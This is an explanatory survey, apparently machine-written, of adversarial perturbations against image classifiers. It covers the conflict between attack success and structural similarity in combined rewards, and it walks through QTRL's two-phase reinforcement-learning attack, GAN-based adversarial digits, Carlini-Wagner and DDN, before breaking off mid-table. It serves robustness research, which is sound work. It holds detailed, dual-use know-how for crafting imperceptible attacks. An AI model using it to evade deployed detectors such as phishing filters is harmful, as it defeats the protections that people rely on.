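# Attack success and perceptual similarity in adversarial perturbations, and why rewards that combine them conflict

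## Adversarial perturbations, structural similarity and attacks learned by reinforcement

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that makes a classifier give the wrong answer while the image still looks the same to a person. A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed list of classes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels one photograph "panda" but gives a different label to a second photograph that the human eye cannot tell from the first. If x is the original image and δ is the perturbation, the classifier under attack, or victim model, classifies x correctly but x + δ incorrectly. The altered image x + δ is called an adversarial example.

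A good adversarial perturbation fools the model and is hard to notice, but improving one of these qualities usually worsens the other. Researchers who train attacking programs by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) report that a single reward combining both goals is hard to learn from.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They built one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Their results on handwritten digits show that the direction of a change matters much more than its size, so an attacker has to search for the right direction. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 took a simple linear classifier from mostly right to always wrong. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable,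 yet about half of them still got the right label.

Robustness testers run such searches to find out how easily a classifier fails, but a weak attack can miss failures that a stronger one would find. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed this with defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The paper's new attacks succeeded against it on every image, which showed that the defence had stopped the earlier attacks without removing the underlying weakness.

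Testers want attacks that succeed without being noticed. A changed label is a mistake only if the image still resembles the original. If someone pastes a bus over a photo of a panda, "bus" is the correct answer, and the classifier has shown no weakness. A person or a filter that notices tampering can also stop the attack. Testers can use the images they find to improve classifiers. Sarkar et al. (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-Box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, retrained classifiers on such images and made them markedly more robust.

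Real attacks often fall well short of the invisibility that testers require. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images, with no sign of careful optimisation.

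### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the victim model, including its weights. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the model's output. Few real attackers have this access, but NIST explains that white-box attacks are still studied because they test a system against the worst adversary it could meet.

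A black-box attacker has no access to the model's gradients and must learn by sending it images and observing the outputs. In a score-based attack, the model returns a probability for each class, so the attacker can see how those probabilities shift as the image changes. A decision-based attack is harder because the model returns only the final label. Each query takes time and risks detection, so the attacker tries to minimize the number of queries as well as the model's accuracy and the visible damage to the image.

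A transfer attack can work without querying the target model. The attacker builds the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, where gradients are available, and then uses it against the target. This works because networks tend to be vulnerable to the same perturbations, although in the first experiments the overlap was only partial. Szegedy and colleagues tested perturbations made for one small digit-recognition network on another with layers half as wide. The second network misclassified 20.3% of the images, but made no errors when the images were altered with somewhat larger random noise.

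### Two classic problems

Long before anyone trained an agent to attack, researchers had two ways to formulate the task, and both handle the conflict between attack success and perceptual similarity by making one of them a constraint. Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, call the formulations Max Loss and Min Norm.

Max Loss fixes how much the image may change and asks for the most damage:

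maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label and L is the victim's loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to y. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of δ, and ε is the perturbation budget.

Min Norm demands an error and asks for the smallest change that produces one:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y

The letter p identifies the norm. Carlini and Wagner list the usual ones: L₀ counts the altered pixels, L₂ is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. An L∞ budget lets every pixel value change by up to ε. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) sets ε at 7/255 for the L∞ attacks it builds on, which is seven steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

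The standard white-box method for Max Loss is projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) promoted it as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. The method repeatedly changes every pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and if the result lies outside the budget, it moves the image back to the nearest point inside. It maximises only the loss, and the budget is its only constraint on similarity to the original image.

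Min Norm is harder because the condition "the label must be wrong" provides no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues replaced this condition with a penalty for missing a particular wrong label. They minimised c times the size of the perturbation plus the loss for that label, and searched over values of c until they found a close image with the label they wanted. Weighted sums of the two goals therefore date from the beginning of the field. But Szegedy and colleagues chose c separately for each image after seeing the results of earlier values, whereas an agent with one fixed reward can't adjust the weight in this way.

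### Success and confidence

Fooling a classifier can mean getting it to choose a wrong label or making it confident in that label. A classifier gives each class a probability, the probabilities add up to 1, and its label is the most probable class. Suppose a three-class model gives an altered image of a panda 0.34 for panda, 0.36 for gibbon and 0.30 for bear. The attack has succeeded because the label is wrong. Altering the image further to raise gibbon to 0.99 would increase the model's confidence, but the attack would be no more successful because the label would stay the same.

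Success is therefore binary for each image, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds. Misclassification confidence, the probability that the victim model assigns to a wrong class, is continuous and can keep rising after the attack has succeeded. The probability approaches 1 without reaching it, while the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes it, have no upper bound, and nor does the usual loss, −log of the true class's probability. A program that maximises any of these can always increase it further, and will keep making the image less similar to the original to do so.

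Extra confidence can be worth the added distortion when an attack must transfer to another network. Carlini and Wagner built high-confidence examples on an undefended network and found that they also fooled the distilled one. The extra confidence is much less useful to an attacker who can query the victim directly and see that the label has flipped.

### Structural similarity

Norms are easy to compute, but they treat each pixel independently. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance perfectly measures similarity as humans perceive it. The most common replacement is the structural similarity index (SSIM), from *Image Quality Assessment* by Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004). They assume that human vision is adapted to pick out structure, so a similarity index should measure how much of the structure is preserved.

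SSIM compares two images one small window at a time. For a single window, the form that Wang, Bovik and Sheikh (2005), in *Structural Similarity Based Image Quality Assessment*, give is equivalent to the product of two fractions:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)] × [(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to a window in the original image and the same window in the altered image. In the left-hand fraction, μ is the window's average brightness, and the fraction equals 1 when the two averages are equal. The right-hand fraction measures contrast and structure together. Each σ is a standard deviation, which is large when the window has strong lights and darks, and σ₁₂ is the covariance, which is large when the lights and darks fall in the same places in both images. This fraction can be negative if the pattern reverses, so that light becomes dark. The small constants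 C₁ and C₂ keep the fractions stable when a window is nearly black or nearly flat. For 8-bit images, they are usually about 6.5 and 58.5.

If a window has an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, brightening every pixel by 10 leaves the right-hand fraction at 1 and lowers the left-hand one to about 0.995, so SSIM is about 0.995. Adding random noise that has a standard deviation of 10 and is uncorrelated with the pattern leaves the average and the covariance unchanged but doubles the window's variance, which lowers SSIM to about 0.72. Both changes have the same mean squared error, the average of the squared pixel differences, so their L₂ norms are equal.

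Real images behave the same way. Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a boat by several methods, all with nearly the same squared error. Its structural similarity to the original was 0.99 after a uniform shift in brightness and 0.71 after a blur.

In most work on attacks, "SSIM" means the plain average of scores from an 11-by-11-pixel window that slides across the whole image, with more weight given to pixels near the window's centre. Two identical images score 1. Once the original image x is fixed, the score depends only on the perturbation δ, so the formula can be rewritten in terms of δ.

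A newer alternative is LPIPS, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It uses the internal features of a neural network to compute a distance between two images, and a lower distance means they are more alike.

### An attack as a reinforcement-learning problem

Projected gradient descent starts over for each image, whereas an attacker trained by reinforcement learning can improve with practice. The learner, called the agent, repeatedly observes a situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Over many attempts, it comes to prefer actions that lead to higher rewards.

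Domico and colleagues model an attack as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for step-by-step decisions. The state, which the agent observes, consists of the current image, its true label and the probabilities that the victim model returns. An action is a small change to the image. In their experiments, the agent picks five of the image's 3,072 pixel values and shifts each by at most 0.05. The environment applies the change, queries the victim once and gives the agent a reward. In the simpler version, the reward is the fall in the log of the true class's probability. An episode is one complete attack on one image, ending when the victim misclassifies the image or the agent runs out of steps.

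The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. Here it is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so as to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards over an episode:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Domico and colleagues use 0.99, so a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% of its original value. This encourages the agent to earn rewards sooner, which also saves queries.

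What the agent learns carries over to new images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, the fixed-budget version of the agent fooled a ResNet-50 network on 55% of the images it had trained on and 59% of images it had never seen. Each episode ends at the network's first error, which matters for the conflict between rewards because the agent cannot keep earning reward for changing the network's confidence after the attack has succeeded.

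At each step, the agent of Sarkar et al. both adds distortion where the victim model is sensitive and removes it where it contributes little to the attack. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) also treats the attack as a decision process, but solves it with a method based on soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that can reuse past experience. On CIFAR-10, this method needed significantly fewer queries to fool a ResNet-18 than Square Attack, a long-standing black-box method that tries random square patches.

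### The combined reward and the Pareto front

A reward that pays only for damage to the victim's confidence gives the agent no reason to keep the picture intact. The obvious repair is to subtract something for lost likeness:

R = f(x + δ) − λ(1 − SSIM)

Here f is the probability that the victim model assigns to a wrong class, and SSIM compares x with x + δ. The weight λ sets how much similarity counts. Nafi and colleagues minimise a similar objective, 1.3 times the true class's probability plus 1.0 times (1 − SSIM), but they use gradients rather than training an agent.

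Take two invented perturbations of the same image, one faint and one strong.

| Perturbation | f | SSIM | R when λ = 1 | R when λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The strong perturbation gets a much higher reward than the faint one when λ is 1, but a lower reward when λ is 10. The order changes at about 4.4. Both perturbations succeed because each gives a wrong class more than half of the probability, so they count equally toward the attack success rate. When λ is 1, the agent therefore gets more reward for damaging the picture further to raise confidence in the wrong class, although the extra confidence does not raise the success rate.

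A very high weight fails in another way. Suppose the untouched image has f = 0.02. Its SSIM is 1, so its reward is 0.02 for any λ. Once λ exceeds 29, that reward is higher than the reward for either perturbation, so the agent's best choice among the three is to leave the image unchanged.

Neither perturbation in the table is better outright, since the strong one has higher confidence and the faint one has higher similarity. A third perturbation, with f = 0.55 and SSIM = 0.95, would be worse than the faint one on both measures, so there would be no reason to choose it for these two goals. Removing every result that is worse than another in this way leaves the Pareto front, the set of results in which neither goal can be improved without worsening the other. The faint and strong perturbations are both on it, and so is the untouched image.

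Changing λ moves the preferred result along the front, but some points may not be preferred at any λ. A fourth perturbation with f = 0.70 and SSIM = 0.93 belongs on the front, because none of the others beats it on both goals. It earns more reward than the faint perturbation only if λ is below 2, and more than the strong one only if λ is above 8.3. No λ meets both conditions, so an agent that maximises R over these options will never pick it, even if it looks like a sensible compromise.

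Researchers have taken four views of the conflict. *Query-Efficient Two-Phase Reinforcement Learning Framework for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which uses this same reward, argues that the goals oppose each other and that an agent should learn to attack first and to preserve similarity afterwards. A second view is that a single combined objective works if its weight adapts to the case. Other researchers would remove similarity from the reward and make it a limit that the agent cannot cross. Finally, some hold that part of the trade-off comes from measurement, so its size depends on which similarity metric the tester uses.

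They disagree on whether attack success and perceptual similarity conflict and, if they do, whether adding them in one reward destabilises training or only means that someone has to choose a weight.

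## The view that the two goals oppose each other and must be learned in turn

Zerou Ma and Tao Feng make the most direct case for teaching the two goals separately. In *Query-Efficient Two-Phase Reinforcement Learning Framework for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, they present an attack called QTRL. Its agent first earns reward only for fooling the victim model, and later also for keeping the image intact.

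Their case begins with a plot. They altered several images step by step and recorded two numbers at each step: the probability that the victim model gave to a target class, and the SSIM between the altered image and the original. The probability rose and the SSIM fell. Three CIFAR-10 photographs picked at random gave much the same pattern, this time with the probability of the likeliest wrong class. Ma and Feng write the result as a pair of slopes:

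df/dδ > 0 and ds/dδ < 0

Here f is the target class's probability and s is SSIM. The combined reward R = f − λ(1 − s) has the gradient

∇R = ∇f + λ∇s

and on their reading the two terms on the right pull against each other. Ma and Feng conclude that a single reward for both goals hinders convergence and makes training less stable. The inference is open to doubt, because the curves follow only the path that each attack happened to take. But it leads to a clear recipe, which is to keep the conflict out of early training, when the policy is still poor.

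The approach comes from curriculum learning, in which a learner starts with an easy task and moves on to harder ones. Here the easy task is to fool the model, however much the picture changes.

### How QTRL trains its agent

QTRL edits a compressed version of an image instead of its pixels. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the first compresses an image to a short list of numbers and the second rebuilds the image from the list. The list has 20 entries for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 384 for CIFAR-10, whose photographs have 3,072 pixel values each. At each step the agent picks one entry and raises or lowers it by a fixed amount, or leaves it unchanged. The second network, called the decoder, turns the new list into an image, and the victim model classifies it.

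This limits the agent to 60 actions for a digit and 1,152 for a photograph. One action can also change many pixels together, which probably helps QTRL succeed in few queries. But an image rebuilt from 384 numbers differs somewhat from the original even if the agent changes nothing, so part of the lost SSIM probably comes from the autoencoder and would be lost under any reward.

The agent is a double deep Q-network. The network estimates the return for each possible action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally chooses at random to keep exploring. Training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the reward just received plus 0.99 times the best estimate for the next state. A second copy of the network supplies the next-state estimate and changes only at intervals, so that the target doesn't shift with every update. Ma and Feng chose Q-learning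 because the actions form a fixed list and the method can reuse stored experience, which saves queries.

In phase I, the reward on CIFAR-10 is

r = (p − p̃) + 3S

where p is the probability of the likeliest wrong class and p̃ is the highest value that this probability has reached so far in the episode. S is 1 if the wrong class has overtaken the correct one and 0 otherwise. Suppose the best wrong class has so far reached 0.30, and an action lifts it to 0.38 while the correct class stands at 0.45. The agent earns 0.08. If the next action lifts the wrong class to 0.47 and the correct class drops to 0.40, the agent earns 0.09 plus the bonus of 3. The small payments guide the agent towards an error, but nearly all the reward comes from the error itself.

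After a set number of episodes, training switches to phase II. The reward keeps both attack terms and gains two for similarity:

r′ = (p − p̃) + 5S + B − P

The bonus B is 5 × (SSIM − 0.95), limited to between 0 and 1. The penalty P is a fixed amount applied when SSIM is below 0.85. For MNIST, the thresholds are lower, at 0.80 and 0.75.

Phase II therefore uses a combined reward, but QTRL delays it until the agent has a policy that can already attack. In Ma and Feng's algorithm, each phase II episode starts from a clean image and stops at the first wrong label, as in phase I. Only the policy carries over, although their description of the second perturbation as starting from the first suggests that the agent refines a finished adversarial image. To score better on similarity, the agent has to find an attack that distorts the image less before the label changes.

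QTRL also retrains the agent on hard images. In phase I, every image on which the attack fails goes into a pool, and the agent periodically trains again on a sample from it. In phase II, the pool also includes images that the agent changed too much, even though the attack succeeded. The algorithm uses the same symbol for the cut-off for too much change and for the bonus threshold, which suggests that both are 0.95. If so, most CIFAR-10 images would count as hard.

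### What the second phase adds

On CIFAR-10, QTRL fooled ResNet-32 on 99.5% of images, with an average SSIM of 0.765 and 4.65 queries per image. It fooled VGG-19 on 99.7%, with an average SSIM of 0.738 and 4.25 queries per image. On MNIST, it succeeded every time against two networks and used 11 to 13 queries. The SSIMs there were about 0.70, low enough that a person might well notice the change.

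These query counts are very low. For the same ResNet-32 task, Ma and Feng list 60 queries for an earlier reinforcement-learning attack and 353 for SimBA-DCT, a search method that needs no training. The counts exclude the agent's training. To find how many images it takes to offset that training, Ma and Feng divide the resources it uses by the resources saved through fewer queries on each image. If training took the equivalent of a million queries, QTRL would become more efficient overall than SimBA-DCT after about 2,900 images.

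A comparison of QTRL with white-box attacks on MNIST shows the trade-off between success and similarity across methods. Projected gradient descent fooled a ResNet-50 on every digit, but with an SSIM of only 0.440. Carlini and Wagner's attack had an SSIM of 0.998 but succeeded on only 61.9% of digits. That rate is surprisingly low for an attack that usually succeeds on undefended networks, so the attack's settings may have reduced it. QTRL, which had no access to gradients, succeeded on 100% with an SSIM of 0.703.

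None of this tests the claim about phases. For that, Ma and Feng measured the agent at the end of each phase, and then trained two agents with a single reward from start to finish. The averages against ResNet-32 are:

| Training | Success rate | SSIM | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I only | 95.9% | 0.715 | 11.41 |
| Phase I, then phase II | 99.5% | 0.765 | 4.65 |
| Attack reward throughout | 99.0% | 0.746 | 5.06 |
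| Combined reward throughout | 98.4% | 0.758 | 5.28 |

Most of the improvement from phase I to phase II, which Ma and Feng take as strong evidence for their design, also appeared in an agent trained throughout on the attack reward alone. That agent's success rate was 3.1 points above the phase I figure, compared with 3.6 for the two-phase agent, and its SSIM was 0.031 higher, compared with 0.050. The most likely explanation is that the phase I agent had not finished learning. It also can't have been on the Pareto front, since further training improved both success and similarity.

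The last row bears most directly on the claim that a combined reward hinders learning. An agent trained on both goals from the first episode fooled the victim on 98.4% of images, with an SSIM only 0.007 below that of the two-phase agent. Most of the gap in success comes from one class. QTRL trains a separate Q-network for each class, so each average covers ten training runs. On horses, the combined reward reached 91.0% success with 12.4 queries, against 100% and 3.8 for the two-phase agent. Without horses, the success rates are 99.2% for the combined reward and 99.4% for the two-phase agent, and the combined reward needs slightly fewer queries. One bad run in ten might be the instability Ma and Feng mean. But the two-phase agent also had a poor run, on dogs, where the combined reward did better on all three measures and reached an SSIM of 0.747 against 0.660. With only one result per class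 and method, it is hard to tell whether these poor runs reflect instability or chance.

The thresholds in phase II also raise doubt about how much the similarity terms taught the agent. On CIFAR-10, the average SSIM was below 0.85 for every class and both victim models. A typical finished image therefore received no bonus and the full penalty, and a slightly more similar one would have received the same. A fixed penalty at every step does reward finishing sooner, and fewer steps mean less distortion, so the penalty may have improved SSIM mainly by shortening attacks. The success bonus also rose from 3 to 5 at the switch, which makes it harder to credit the improvement to the similarity terms.

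Ma and Feng use a separate network for each class because, they say, reinforcement learning is unstable in attack tasks. They evidently did not rely on the two phases alone to keep training stable.

### A generator that learns realism first

Ma and Feng inferred the conflict from curves. Dunn, Melham and Kroening (2019) describe a similar conflict in *Generating Realistic Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs using Dual-Objective GAN Training*. They encountered it while training a network to draw handwritten digits that a classifier would misread. This task has no original image, so realism replaces similarity as the goal, and a person should be unable to tell the generated digits from real ones.

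The drawing network, or generator, takes random numbers and the name of a digit and produces an image. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, it is paired with a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Dunn and colleagues gave the generator a second loss, which falls as the classifier under attack becomes more likely to misclassify the digit.

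Each loss has a gradient, and the cosine of the angle between the two gradients measures how well they agree. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Dunn and colleagues argue that the two gradients may be directly opposed at some points in training. When the cosine is near −1, gradients of similar length mostly cancel. For example, two gradients of length 1 with a cosine of −0.9 add up to a step of length 0.45. If one gradient is much longer than the other, the sum follows the longer one and the other goal gets worse. Opposed gradients could be a fault in the training or a normal sign of any trade-off.

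Dunn and colleagues illustrate the problem with a generator whose digits look perfect except for one small artefact that fools the classifier. Removing the artefact would make the digits realistic, but they would no longer fool the classifier. Strengthening it would fool the classifier more reliably but make the digits easier for the discriminator to detect, so training can get stuck at this point.

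Dunn and colleagues regard this conflict as local. Images that are both realistic and misclassified exist, but the nearest realistic image to the generator's current output may lie in the opposite direction from the nearest misclassified one. Their claim is weaker than that of Ma and Feng, who call the conflict structural. If Dunn and colleagues are right, a better way of training the generator could achieve both goals without sacrificing much of either.

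They also explain why such traps should be common. Adversarial examples seem to lie close to almost any point in the space of possible images, whereas realistic images occupy only small regions of it. A generator learning from scratch to produce realistic images will pass through many points where the classifier already errs but the image doesn't look like a digit, and the attack loss can keep it there.

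Their main remedy is to train the GAN in the ordinary way first, for realism alone, and to add the attack objective only once it generates good digits. They reason that a generator already producing realistic images has the best chance of reaching nearby realistic images that the classifier misclassifies.

They also made each loss fade once the generator had met its goal. Before combining the losses, they passed each one, l, through a scaling function:

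s(l) = 2 + l if l is above 0, and 1 + eˡ otherwise

The attack loss is positive while the classifier reads the digit correctly and negative once it misreads it. The loss is scaled so that a small improvement counts in full above zero, about 5% as much at −3, and less than 1% as much at −5. The generator therefore gains little by making the classifier more confident in its mistake. The final loss is the product of the two scaled losses, which gave more realistic images than their sum. Since a scaled loss never falls below 1, the realism loss still affects the product when the attack fully succeeds.

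In early runs by Dunn and colleagues, the share of misread digits rose quickly to almost 100% and stayed there, but the images were less realistic than the researchers had hoped. They responded by choosing the loss at random for each update of the generator. With a probability of 0.1, which they call the attack rate, the update uses the product of the attack and realism losses, and otherwise it uses the realism loss alone. Averaged over many updates, this is close to a weighted sum with a low weight on the attack. But because most individual updates follow realism alone, they can move the generator out of a place where the two gradients would cancel.

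Dunn and colleagues tested the method on a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 94.2% of test digits, no perturbation changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could alter its output. The guarantee covers only small changes to existing images, and the generator caused errors by drawing new ones. Human judges said that about 80% of the digits the classifier misread did show the digit requested. Other judges tried to pick out one generated digit from among nine real ones. They would fail 90% of the time if the generated digits were perfectly realistic, and they failed about half the time. The failure rate was about the same for digits from a generator with no attack training. By this measure, attack training reduced realism little, which fits the researchers' view that the conflict is only local.

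### Switching goals at every step

An attacker who has the victim model's gradients can alternate between the two goals while working on a single image. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) does this with a measure of colour difference that matches human vision better than pixel values do. The method checks the label before each step, then raises the classification loss if the label is still correct or reduces the colour difference if it is wrong. The image crosses back and forth over the boundary between right and wrong labels, and the method keeps the misclassified version closest to the original. The attacker sets the length of each step independently of the gradient's size, so a large gradient for one goal can't outweigh the other.

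Zhao and colleagues also built an attack that minimises a weighted sum of the two goals. It succeeded on every image, but the right weight varied a great deal from image to image and took a long search to find. With a budget of 300 iterations per image, the attack left an average colour difference of about 150, and with 9,000 iterations it left 68. They alternated between the goals to avoid this search.

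*SPAA* (2020) adapts this method to attacks that project a pattern of light onto a real object so that a classifier misidentifies it. Minimizing a weighted sum of the attack loss and the stealth loss worked less well than alternating between them. This is more direct evidence for alternating than Ma and Feng's comparison, although it comes from searching for one pattern, not training an agent.

Another approach pursues both goals at every step and removes only the part of each gradient that harms the other goal. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses this to protect photographs of faces, perturbing them so that deepfake software produces visibly wrong results. When the gradients of two losses conflict, the method subtracts from each the component that runs against the other. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of −0.6. The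 subtraction turns them into (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 0.8), and a small step along either no longer damages the goal it opposed before. The method fails if the cosine is exactly −1, because the subtraction then leaves nothing of either gradient.

Li and colleagues report that the sum of three losses, one for disrupting the deepfake, one for SSIM and one for the image's broad, low-frequency content, protected only 24.8% of photographs. With the subtraction, the rate returned to 100%. Their other results make the conflict with SSIM look much milder. Adding only the disruption and SSIM losses also protected every photograph, and it raised SSIM from 0.938 to 0.963 compared with disruption alone. Protection fell only when the low-frequency loss was included. That three-part sum also had the highest SSIM of any version, 0.994, against 0.986 after the subtraction, which suggests that it put too much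 weight on appearance. The version with the subtraction has nine adjustable weights, so some of the recovery may be due to better weighting.

### Which goal to teach first

QTRL teaches the attack first and Dunn's generator learns realism first, yet both reportedly succeed. The opposite orders make sense because each method first teaches what its learner lacks. QTRL's agent starts every episode with an image close to the original, so it already has most of the similarity but no attack success. An untrained generator's images have no realism but easily cause classifier errors, as the early runs showed.

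Both methods keep training on the first goal after adding the second. QTRL keeps the attack terms and raises the success bonus, and Dunn and colleagues still spend about nine updates in ten on realism alone. Both methods also limit the reward for confidence once the classifier has made its mistake. QTRL does this by ending the episode, and Dunn and colleagues do it with a loss that fades. A learner trained on both goals at once could have the same limit, so any benefit from the limit is not evidence for training in phases. The feature of both methods that is specific to phases is that the learner is already good at one goal when it starts training on both.

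The change need not be sudden. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which attacks the recognition of traffic signs with patches along their edges, applies the attack loss at full strength from the first step but phases in the losses that control texture. The weight on a texture loss at step t is

λ × min(1, t/T)

so it grows steadily from zero and reaches its full value λ at step T. The reason given is that texture losses have large values and many dimensions, and could dominate the gradient early in training. This is a problem of size, and it would arise even if the two gradients were at right angles.

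*When World Models Dream Wrong* (2026) uses the opposite order in an attack on world models, which generate video of how a scene will develop. Its first stage preserves the quality of the video, and its second steers the content towards an error. Judging by the reported drops, the full attack succeeds in about 32% of untargeted cases and 55% of targeted ones. The quality stage alone succeeds in 4% and 3%. The attack stage alone succeeds in only 6% and 11%, because its video is too poor to count as a successful attack. Better quality helps the attack here, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the goals simply oppose each other. The comparison has no version that pursues both goals together from the start, so it can't show that they had to be pursued in turn.

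In the same experiments, the quality stage, which comes first, stops when its loss falls to a set threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.10, gave the best video quality, but it tended to leave the optimisation stuck in a local minimum, where the attack stage had trouble making progress.

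## The view that one combined objective works if its weight is adapted

Many of the most effective attacks on single images optimize a weighted sum of attack success and perceptual similarity. Their designers accept that the two goals trade off, but they think the sum fails because its weight is wrong. A weight that suits one image can be thousands of times too high or too low for another. If they are right, an attacker should adjust the weight and need not pursue the goals in turn.

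### An attack term that switches off

The model for these attacks is the one that Carlini and Wagner used against defensive distillation. It minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ)

where the attack term f is

f(x′) = max(max Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ), with the inner maximum over every class i except t

Z is a logit, t is the wrong class that the attacker wants, and κ is a confidence setting, normally 0. While another class has a higher logit than t, f equals the difference between the highest logit and t's. Once t has the highest logit, f is 0 and remains 0 however much further t's logit rises. A function that slopes up to a point and is flat beyond it is called a hinge. The weight c multiplies the attack term, so it works the opposite way from λ, and a c of 10 corresponds to a λ of 0.1.

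On the flat part of the hinge, the attack term has no gradient, so only the size term moves the image, bringing it back towards the original until t is about to lose its lead. The attack therefore doesn't reduce similarity to gain confidence it doesn't need. An attacker who needs more confidence can raise κ. When Carlini and Wagner applied perturbations made for one digit classifier to another, the share that still worked rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at a κ of about 20. When the second classifier was distilled, this took a κ of 40.

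A simplified case shows what the hinge does. Suppose "panda" leads "gibbon" by 3.2, and each unit of perturbation in the best direction cuts the lead by 2. A perturbation of size s leaves a lead of 3.2 − 2s, so the label changes at a size of 1.6. The attack minimises

s² + c × max(3.2 − 2s, 0)

Below s = 1.6, the slope of this sum is 2s − 2c, so the attack settles at s = c if c is below 1.6. With c = 1, it stops at a size of 1, and the image is still classified as a panda. With c = 10, it stops at 1.6, where the hinge becomes flat. Without the hinge, it would continue to a size of 10 and give "gibbon" an unnecessary lead of 16.8.

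The attack term also has to be on a suitable scale. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on handwritten digits. Two of them applied the same hinge, one to the logits and the other to the probabilities. For an average target class, the logit version always succeeded. Even with a search choosing c separately for each image, the probability version succeeded on between 44% and 74% of images, depending on how the attack kept pixel values within range.

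An attack term based on probabilities works badly because its gradient changes so much between the original image and the adversarial example. A trained network is nearly certain about a clean image, so a small change to the image barely moves the probabilities. For a similar attack term, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to start changing the image is therefore about half a million times too large near the adversarial example, where the attack term overwhelms the similarity term. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so a single c can keep the terms balanced throughout.

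This matters for the combined reward because its attack term is a probability. Early in an attack, the agent would gain almost no reward for progress towards an error but would receive the full penalty for lost similarity. Training could easily stall at that stage because of the attack term's scale.

### Searching for the weight

In the simplified case, the smallest c that works is 1.6, and an attacker can find it by bisection. Since 1 fails and 2 succeeds, the attacker tries 1.5, which fails, then 1.75, which succeeds, and keeps halving the interval. Any c above 1.6 would give the same perturbation, so the search looks unnecessary.

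In real networks, a large c can make the attack end up at a needlessly large perturbation, because the first steps of gradient descent follow whichever direction lowers f fastest, regardless of the perturbation's size. Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on handwritten digits. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations. The smallest c that succeeded gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time. For each image, they tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each value.

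Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, recorded the value of c that the search found for each digit. For images of the same kind, the values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. The values were often higher for networks trained on adversarial examples.

The same researchers also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack without the full search, using 100 steps and one fixed c. They chose the best c and step size for each set of images. When any wrong label would do, the fixed weight worked on at least 99.4% of images. It did much worse when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label. With the hardest target for each digit, it succeeded 31.7% of the time, against 100% for the full search. Splitting the 100 steps among four values of c raised this to 69.9%, but the successful perturbations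 were nearly twice as large as those from the full search. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the fixed weight produced the hardest target label for 66.2% of images.

### Changing the norm at every step

Rony and colleagues replaced the search with a method called decoupled direction and norm (DDN). It keeps a current size for the perturbation, starting at 1, and repeats four operations:

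1. It takes a step of set length in the direction that most raises the classification loss.
2. If the current image already fools the network, it shrinks the allowed size by 5%. If not, it increases the size by 5%.
3. It rescales the perturbation to exactly that size.
4. It clips any pixel value that has gone out of range.

The method takes only the direction of the perturbation from the gradient and sets its size according to the label. After 100 shrinking steps, the size would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, which is roughly the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. Near the boundary, the method alternates between shrinking and growing the perturbation. Since 0.95 × 1.05 is 0.9975, each pair of steps lowers the size by 0.25%, so the search becomes finer as it goes.

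These are the results when any wrong label counts:

| Attack | Success, CIFAR-10 | Mean L₂, CIFAR-10 | Success, ImageNet | Mean L₂, ImageNet | Gradients per ImageNet image |
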